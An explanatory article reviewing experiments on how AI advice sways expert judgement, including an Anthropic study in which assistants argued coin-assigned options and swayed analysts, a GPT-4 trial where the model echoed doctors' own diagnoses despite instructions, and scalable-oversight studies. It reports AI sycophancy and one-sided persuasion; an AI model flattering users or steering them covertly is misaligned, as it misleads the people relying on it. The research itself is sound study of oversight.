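The share of deferential participants was usually higher when the output came first. Among the public, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, but it was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among the doctors was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. The experiment divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four people.

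Xu and colleagues' preprint calls the result "clear evidence" for asking clinicians first. The journal version, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026), says only that showing the diagnosis first may lead to stronger anchoring.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Many professional judgements, unlike the diagnosis of a skin condition, have more than one reasonable answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied how far an assistant could influence such judgements. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, they recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to identify causes. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without it.

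The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether an advisory programme was worth expanding. They had to decide how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how to weight the data, and each decision had two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, according to The Insider's Russian report *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

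A coin toss determined which option each assistant supported. The researchers instructed each assistant to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give it up if the evidence favoured the other one. They did not tell the analysts about these instructions.

The analysts chose the assistant's option in 86% of the decisions. Obozrevatel's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian report, gives the figures for each decision: 92% for the productivity measure, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the comparison and 81% for the coverage. Without any influence, agreement would have been about 50%, because a coin toss decided which option the assistant supported. About 50 of every 100 decisions would therefore have gone against the assistant, but only 14 did, so the assistant changed about 36 of those 50, or 72%.

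Some analysts had stated a preference before the assistant gave its argument. They changed their minds 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often they would have changed their minds anyway, a comparison that the pathology study lacked. It may be too low, because agreement may have discouraged analysts from reconsidering, but the assistant's disagreement probably caused most of the changes in the 60%.

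### Was it persuasion or good advice?

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, points out that following a sound argument for a reasonable option does not mean giving up independence. That is a fair defence of any individual analyst, but the merit of the arguments can't explain the group's choices, because the option most analysts chose depended on the coin flip. An analyst who had given equal attention to the case for the other option should have been much harder to persuade. The assistant argued for only one option, and the obvious alternative is for it to present both sides.

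The experiment also can't show how much of the influence came from the arguments. The published accounts mention no group whose assistant recommended an option without defending it, so a recommendation alone might have worked almost as well. Because Claude Code can carry out the analysis itself, accepting its preferred method may have been less work than insisting on another. Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave the assistants stronger preferences than they might have in ordinary use, so the assistants' influence could be smaller there.

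TecnoAndroid also describes research by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi on the effect of wrong suggestions. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw an AI's deliberately wrong suggestions, they chose that option much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions, while their confidence almost doubled. Payment for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

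When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% used the assistant's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. In the final questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the assistant's. According to Obozrevatel, the assistant had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced the analysts who said the assistant had taken the lead.

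People don't credit a colleague for every good point, so the missing acknowledgements don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. Without them, though, a manager who sees that the analyst's reasons match the assistant's may take this as support from two independent sources. Obozrevatel reports a similar risk between teams, whose conclusions could appear independent when they reflect a preference that their assistants share.

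The assistant had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid reports that the effect on the overall recommendation was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069, one-sided). By then the analysts had numerical results to compare with a threshold, a productivity gain of 3% to 4%. A clear standard may have made them harder to persuade, although the assistant could already have affected the results through the choice of method.

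The experiment also does not show that the analysts would have done better alone. Three of the 50 who used the assistant made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the assistant and 90 minutes without it. But the 11 had chosen not to use the assistant and had less experience on average, so the assistant may not explain these differences.

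### A second opinion influenced by the first

The analysts' assistant supported its assigned option whatever the analyst thought. A language model can also repeat a reviewer's own view to her, because she has told it what she thinks. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. The doctors diagnosed up to six written cases based on real patients, with help from a customised version of GPT-4.

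In the first-opinion workflow, 27 doctors entered the case and could see the system's analysis before they answered. In the second-opinion workflow, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and criticise both. The resulting explanation is tailored to the doctor because it addresses her own diagnoses and shows where the system disagrees with them.

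| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with a second opinion from the system | 82% |
| Doctors with a first opinion from the system | 85% |
| System alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with both workflows than with ordinary resources, and the 3-point difference between the workflows was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the system's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). If a system is better than the doctors, anchoring on its answer can raise their scores, so this result doesn't show that they evaluated the advice well. Second opinions raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

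The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the system's analysis did not seem independent of the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues then compared 29 of the system's analyses from each workflow, matched by case, with the first answers of doctors in the second-opinion group.

| Complete overlap with the doctor's first answers | System had not seen the answers (first opinion) | System had seen the answers (second opinion) |
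|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

The first column shows how often the system would match a doctor by coincidence. For the diagnoses, it matched in 1 of 29 cases, compared with 14 of 29 when it had seen the doctor's answers. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The doctor's input influenced the model's independent analysis despite an explicit instruction to complete that analysis before considering the input. A language model generates its answer from all the text in the conversation, and telling it to ignore part of that text does not remove it. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, these models' tendency to agree with the user, which research has linked to training that rewards answers people like.

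### What the agreement is worth

The system gave five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the doctor's and still add two of its own. A second opinion could therefore be useful even when it drew on the first, although agreement between the two is then less informative.

Suppose a doctor is 50% sure of a diagnosis. An independent system would list it 90% of the time if it was correct and 30% of the time if it was wrong. When she sees it on the list, her confidence should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But suppose the system simply repeats her diagnosis half of the time and judges independently the other half. It would then list a correct diagnosis 95% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and a wrong one 65% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). Its agreement should raise her confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.65), or 59%. If she believes that the system is independent, she will be 16 points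 too confident. (These figures are invented.)

A written explanation makes the mistake easier. The model returns the doctor's own diagnosis with supporting evidence from the patient's record, some of which the doctor may not have considered, so the diagnosis looks like the result of a separate analysis. The employment counsellors became slightly more confident when feature lists matched their apparent beliefs, but the model that produced those lists had no information about what each counsellor thought.

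In Everett and colleagues' trial, 97% of the second-opinion doctors said the system's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, as did 96% of the first-opinion doctors. The first-opinion doctors had not entered their answers beforehand, so the repetition of doctors' own answers can't be the only reason for the increase.

Software could prevent the problem by running the model on the case alone, saving its diagnoses, and only then giving it the doctor's answer for comparison. Similarly, when the exercise experiment contrasted the suggestion with the participant's own choice, that choice affected the explanation but not the suggestion, so agreement between the suggestion and the choice was still informative.

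### When poor reasons are easy to see

An explanation can also help people reject a wrong prediction if its reasons are visibly poor. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from a 2019 experiment with 4,302 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read one sentence from a radiology report, along with the sentences around it, and decided whether that sentence described something normal or abnormal.

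One group worked without help, another saw a classifier's prediction, and a third also saw the words that had contributed most to the prediction. For example, the third group might read that the classifier associated "normal" and "clear" with a normal diagnosis. These explanations were fixed sentences with the words filled in, and were not written by a language model.

At least three people in each condition judged each sentence, and Genc and colleagues used the majority answer. They treated the majority answer from the group without help as the first impression that readers in the other groups would have had. The table shows how often the majority in those other groups was right about sentences that most of the group without help had misjudged.

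| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| Prediction wrong | 25% | 50% |

In the study of moles, written explanations moved people towards both right and wrong predictions, whereas here the explanations moved readers towards right predictions and away from wrong ones. Genc and colleagues report that the reasons given for wrong predictions often seemed unrelated to the diagnosis. For instance, an explanation might list "left", "canal" or "cochlear nerve" as signs of an abnormality. Readers can see without medical training that "left" is not a symptom, and noticing this gives them a reason to go back to the sentence.

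The regression results fit this account. The explanations improved accuracy significantly when the classifier's confidence was low and had almost no effect when it was high, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. When its confidence is low, the classifier may be more likely to rely on irrelevant words, which would make its mistakes easier to spot.

The increase from 25% to 50% is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. The published averages imply that the first impression and the prediction were both wrong in only about 50 of the 1,048 majority votes, so the comparison is roughly between 6 out of 25 and 12 out of 25. Participants also never revised an answer, because each judged a single sentence and the first impressions came from other people. The explanations made no significant difference where those impressions were right.

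A language model asked to justify the same wrong prediction would be unlikely to give "left" as a reason. It would probably mention a structure in the ear and a condition that can affect it, and the reader would lose the clue that something was wrong. Software could keep the clue by showing the words the classifier relied on next to the model's explanation. Neither Genc and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compared a raw word list with a written explanation of the same mistake, so it is not known how much a fluent explanation would hide.

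## Reasons for and against

The assistants in the experiment with the fifty analysts could have argued for both options, or asked the analysts to write out the arguments for each before choosing. Psychologists studied such remedies long before language models existed, mostly by asking people to come up with the arguments themselves.

### Considering the opposite

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) traces several biases to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with what they believe. If this is right, telling people to be fair should do little to reduce bias, because most people think they are being fair already. Asking them to imagine the opposite should help more, because it makes them think of the possibilities they had left out.

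In one of two experiments, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one with results on each side. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study that contradicts them and come away more convinced than before. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more, both here and in the other experiment, which was about how people test their first impression of someone's personality.

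The doctor who dismisses Wednesday's normal creatinine as a laboratory error could ask herself whether she would have suspected an error if the result had been high. This lets her apply the same standard to normal and high results without any new evidence.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeifer (2000) found that considering the opposite weakens anchoring. They explain this by selective accessibility. On their account, someone who looks for reasons against an anchor also thinks of facts that don't fit it.

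### A witness with a criminal record

In Swedish municipal courts, one professional judge and four lay judges usually decide a criminal case together. The lay judges have no legal training, and regional parliaments elect them for four years. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested whether writing down reasons on both sides would change how these judges assess a witness. Part of the idea is already familiar to lawyers, who say that an opinion "won't write" when a judge thought it sound but finds she can't justify it on paper.

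The researchers posted a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges at these courts and received 239 answers. Another 372 answers came from lay judges. In the invented case, a man charged with assault says he acted in self-defence. One witness, Tony T, recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges had to say whether this conviction counted against his credibility somewhat, clearly, strongly or not at all. The bias at issue was the "devil effect", in which one bad fact about a person has too much influence on how people judge his other qualities.

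Before answering, one group had to write down why the conviction would and would not affect Tony T's credibility. Typical reasons for an effect were that he had shown he was willing to break the law and that he might want revenge. Typical reasons against were that his offence had nothing to do with the assault and that he was testifying under oath.

| Group | Not relevant | Somewhat | Clearly or strongly |
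|---|---|---|---|
| Professional judges, no reasons (143) | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Professional judges, reasons on both sides (96) | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Lay judges, no reasons (201) | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Lay judges, reasons on both sides (171) | 61% | 30% | 8% |

Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that professional judges who gave reasons put less weight on the conviction than those who did not, which they call weak evidence. A probability of 50% would favour neither direction. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so it is slightly more likely that those who gave reasons put more weight on the conviction. The only strong result was that lay judges gave the conviction more weight than professionals did, with a probability above 99%.

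The effect among professional judges comes from seven people in the group without reasons who considered the conviction clearly or strongly relevant. Zenker and colleagues also excluded anyone in the other group who had left the reasons blank, but applied no such test to the group without reasons. A judge who thinks the conviction obviously discredits the witness may be the most likely to skip a question about why it might not. The exclusions could therefore have removed some of the answers that the technique was supposed to prevent.

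It is also unclear whether there was any bias to correct. The case has no agreed right answer, so the researchers counted bias as present if the two groups differed significantly, and counted less weight on the conviction as an improvement. By this definition, if a technique has no effect, nobody counts as biased. Giving the conviction some weight could be reasonable, and most judges gave it none, which left little room for improvement.

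Zenker and colleagues calculate that it would take nearly 13 million participants to confirm an effect as small as the one in their overall comparison. This appears to be a mistake, since the published effect size implies about 13,000, which is still about 20 times the number of professional judges at these courts. An earlier report, *Giving Reasons Pro Et Contra as a Debiasing Technique* (2016), uses the same data, so it doesn't count as a second study.

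The instruction also differs from the one Lord, Lepper and Preston used because it asks for reasons on both sides. A lay judge who already distrusts Tony T has to list reasons for distrusting him, and may think of revenge only because of that request. This is only a possibility, since the difference between the groups is so small, but it is a good reason to test the two instructions separately.

### Training for risk analysts

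Another approach is to train people to recognise confirmation bias, so that they don't need a prompt in every case. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried this with 71 analysts, more than half of those who assess risks such as floods, war and pandemics for a European government. They compared the analysts with 118 master's students in related subjects.

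The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture on cognitive biases and a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which illustrates confirmation bias. Before and after the training, participants answered questions about how they would test a rule or find the cause of an event. Their score was the share of answers in which they tried to confirm a hypothesis when they should have tried to refute it.

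The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on questions about national risks and on general ones. Bias fell by a similar amount in both groups after the training, but on average the analysts still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions in each test, and the students to at least 45%.

Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement could come from having seen similar questions an hour earlier. Half of the participants took the two sets of questions in reverse order, which rules out an easier second set as the explanation. Only 56 of the analysts completed both tests, mostly because others had to miss a session. The study is encouraging evidence that experts can improve, but it can't show how much the training contributed or how long the improvement lasts. The training also didn't include arguing both sides of a case.

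Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked participants how biased they were compared with the average person. Both groups considered themselves less biased than average, and these ratings were unrelated to their measured confirmation bias. This is a problem for any optional remedy, because the reviewers who need it most may not think they need it.

### Two arguments from the same model

These approaches require reviewers to think of the opposite case themselves, which is hard when they know little about the subject. A language model can write that case for them. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people from Prolific. Scalable oversight is research into how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do.

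Each participant answered four hard two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A model had already answered three of the four correctly. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

Participants first gave a probability for each option. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each option, with a warning that at least one must be flawed and both might be. Everyone then questioned the model freely and gave final probabilities, which took about seven minutes per question. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although the introduction to the experiment names a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Either would be far behind the models that professionals use in 2026.

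The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability that it is wrong, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising a probability from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1 to 3, and raising it from 75% to 90% triples them again, from 3 to 9. Each increase adds 1.10 to the log-odds. Evidence with a given likelihood ratio therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever the reader starts, while the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

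They also calculated Brier scores, which show how close people's probabilities were to the truth. For a question with two options, the original formula adds up the squared errors for both:

Brier score = (probability of A − outcome of A)² + (probability of B − outcome of B)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes cost the most.

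| Probability given to the correct answer | Log-odds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 1.62 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.02 |

Many researchers halve this score, and Recchia and colleagues don't state which version they used. Their results make more sense with the full version. With the halved one, both groups would have scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

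| | Both arguments shown | No arguments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Correct final answers | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Someone who started at 50% would give the model's answer a probability of 74% after a log-odds movement of 1.07, and 83% after a movement of 1.60. The arguments therefore made people noticeably more cautious. In an exploratory analysis, people who had seen the arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong (p < 0.001).

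But the arguments did not significantly increase the overall gain in accuracy (p = 0.43). Neither group did better than the model, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers had also predicted that the arguments would help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so that they would hesitate to follow it mainly when it was wrong. The data did not support this (p = 0.48), so the arguments may mostly have made people warier of the model in general.

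### More right answers and a worse score

The group shown both arguments did better when the model was wrong but had a worse Brier score. This is possible because an answer counts as correct if the participant gives it more than 50%, whether 51% or 99%, while the Brier score depends on the exact probability. In an invented example, two people answer four questions, and the model is right about the first three.

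| Probability given to the correct answer | Three questions where the model is right | One question where it is wrong | Correct answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 90% each | 40% | 3 of 4 | 0.195 |
| Doubtful reader | 70% each | 55% | 4 of 4 | 0.236 |

The doubtful reader gets every question right, but she loses more by hesitating over the first three than she gains on the last. Recchia and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result. The group without arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. They caution that the difference might not appear with a less accurate model.

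Which measure matters more depends on the decision. If the ward has to give a place to every patient above 30%, the doctor's estimate only needs to be on the correct side of that threshold. If she also uses her confidence to decide which patients need another test, doubting good advice too much will waste time and money.

The published counts show that people were far from correcting the model reliably. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and they got 72 of these 192 right (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 82% of the other questions right. They rejected the model's wrong answers about twice as often as its right ones, but they needed to reject them more than three times as often to beat the model.

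Even among the 72 successes, 20 required no correction, because the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that this kind of questioning will be less useful with a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives people competently. The same caution applies to the two arguments, since a better writer could make the wrong side sound more convincing.

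### When one side has little to say

The Lojban questions show a basic problem with presenting both sides. The researchers generated a grammatical sentence and shuffled its words at random to produce the wrong option. There is no good argument that the shuffled sentence is grammatical, but the model still had to argue that it was, and participants saw that argument next to the one for the real sentence.

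False balance means giving two sides equal room when the evidence for them is unequal. Suppose the patient on the ward has failing kidneys, and the software lists one reason to expect readmission (Wednesday's creatinine is still high) and one reason not to (his wife makes sure he takes his tablets). If the likelihood ratios are 4 for the creatinine and 0.9 for the help with his tablets (both figures are invented), a 15% base rate of readmission rises to 41% and then falls to 39%. A doctor who lets the two reasons cancel out will stay at 15% and deny him a place in the programme.

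Recchia and colleagues' results are consistent with some false balance, because people who saw both arguments were less willing to trust a model that was usually right. The researchers also cite a study by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models judged the answers of stronger ones. Arguments on both sides improved the judgements when the stronger model was wrong and made them worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy with human participants, though the worse Brier score may be a milder form of the same problem.

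If the system left out the weaker side whenever it was confident, it would avoid false balance, but it would also leave out the objection when it was confidently wrong. For example, if a score was based on Monday's creatinine, the explanation would omit Wednesday's normal result.

It would be safer to keep both sides and show how strong each reason is. The software could show how many similar patients with and without each factor returned to hospital, and indicate when it finds no substantial reason on one side. The explanations in the exercise experiment lacked this information. Recchia and colleagues didn't test arguments that included it, so it isn't known whether reviewers would use it well.

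### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first experiment couldn't check the arguments against outside sources. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 106 freelancers research each answer online for about 20 minutes. Over several weeks, they worked through 48 questions, each with an answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also saw a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its answer.

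The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others. This may be because the questions weren't very good, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. The same thing happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, and think people may have treated support for any claim in the model's answer as support for its conclusion. For example, several true statements about contract law could make a wrong conclusion about a contract look well founded.

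Alternatively, the material online may be misleading on the questions the model got wrong. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answer, and they were right 73% of the time. If they also moved towards the wrong option on the questions the model got wrong, the material would be at least part of the cause. The published figures for this group cover all the questions together, so they don't show whether this happened.

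### Six eye doctors and a prototype

A remedy also has to fit into a working day. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, studied this at a Danish hospital where ophthalmologists screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. A system marks two signs of this damage, bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and labels each image green, yellow or red. When every image was green, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One of them recalled a green image that contained a large tumour, which the system isn't designed to detect.

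The researchers built a prototype with three steps to reduce anchoring. The doctor first examines the images without the labels. If she finds something abnormal, she has to write down why before she sees the system's assessment. If she finds nothing abnormal and the system does, the prototype shows her what it found, a step the researchers call "consider the opposite". This is narrower than the original technique, because the system gives the doctor contrary evidence and she doesn't have to think of any herself.

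Six ophthalmologists tried the prototype and discussed it in interviews. Three believed it would make their diagnoses more accurate but slower. The other three expected no improvement because they thought their diagnoses were already as accurate as possible. Given how the risk analysts rated their own bias, such confidence is a poor guide to whether a doctor would benefit. Four of the six thought showing the system's contrary finding would do most to stop them missing details, especially when they were tired. The study recorded opinions, so it can't show whether the steps reduce anchoring or improve diagnoses.

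The main objection was time. The hospital takes ten images per patient, so a doctor who reviews green images at 5 seconds each saves about 100 seconds over her usual pace. Hiding the labels would remove this saving for every patient. Some doctors also felt that writing a justification would repeat what they already put in the patient's record. However, Bach and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which 19 radiologists took no longer, and were less likely to agree with the system, when they had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing the system's.

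Showing the contrary finding should take the least time, because it interrupts the doctor only when the system has found something she hasn't. But it can't help when both the doctor and the system miss something. When the system finds neither of its two signs, the prototype displays a banner saying so. The researchers added the banner because doctors found it comforting when the system agreed with them, but it would also appear when both had missed a tumour.
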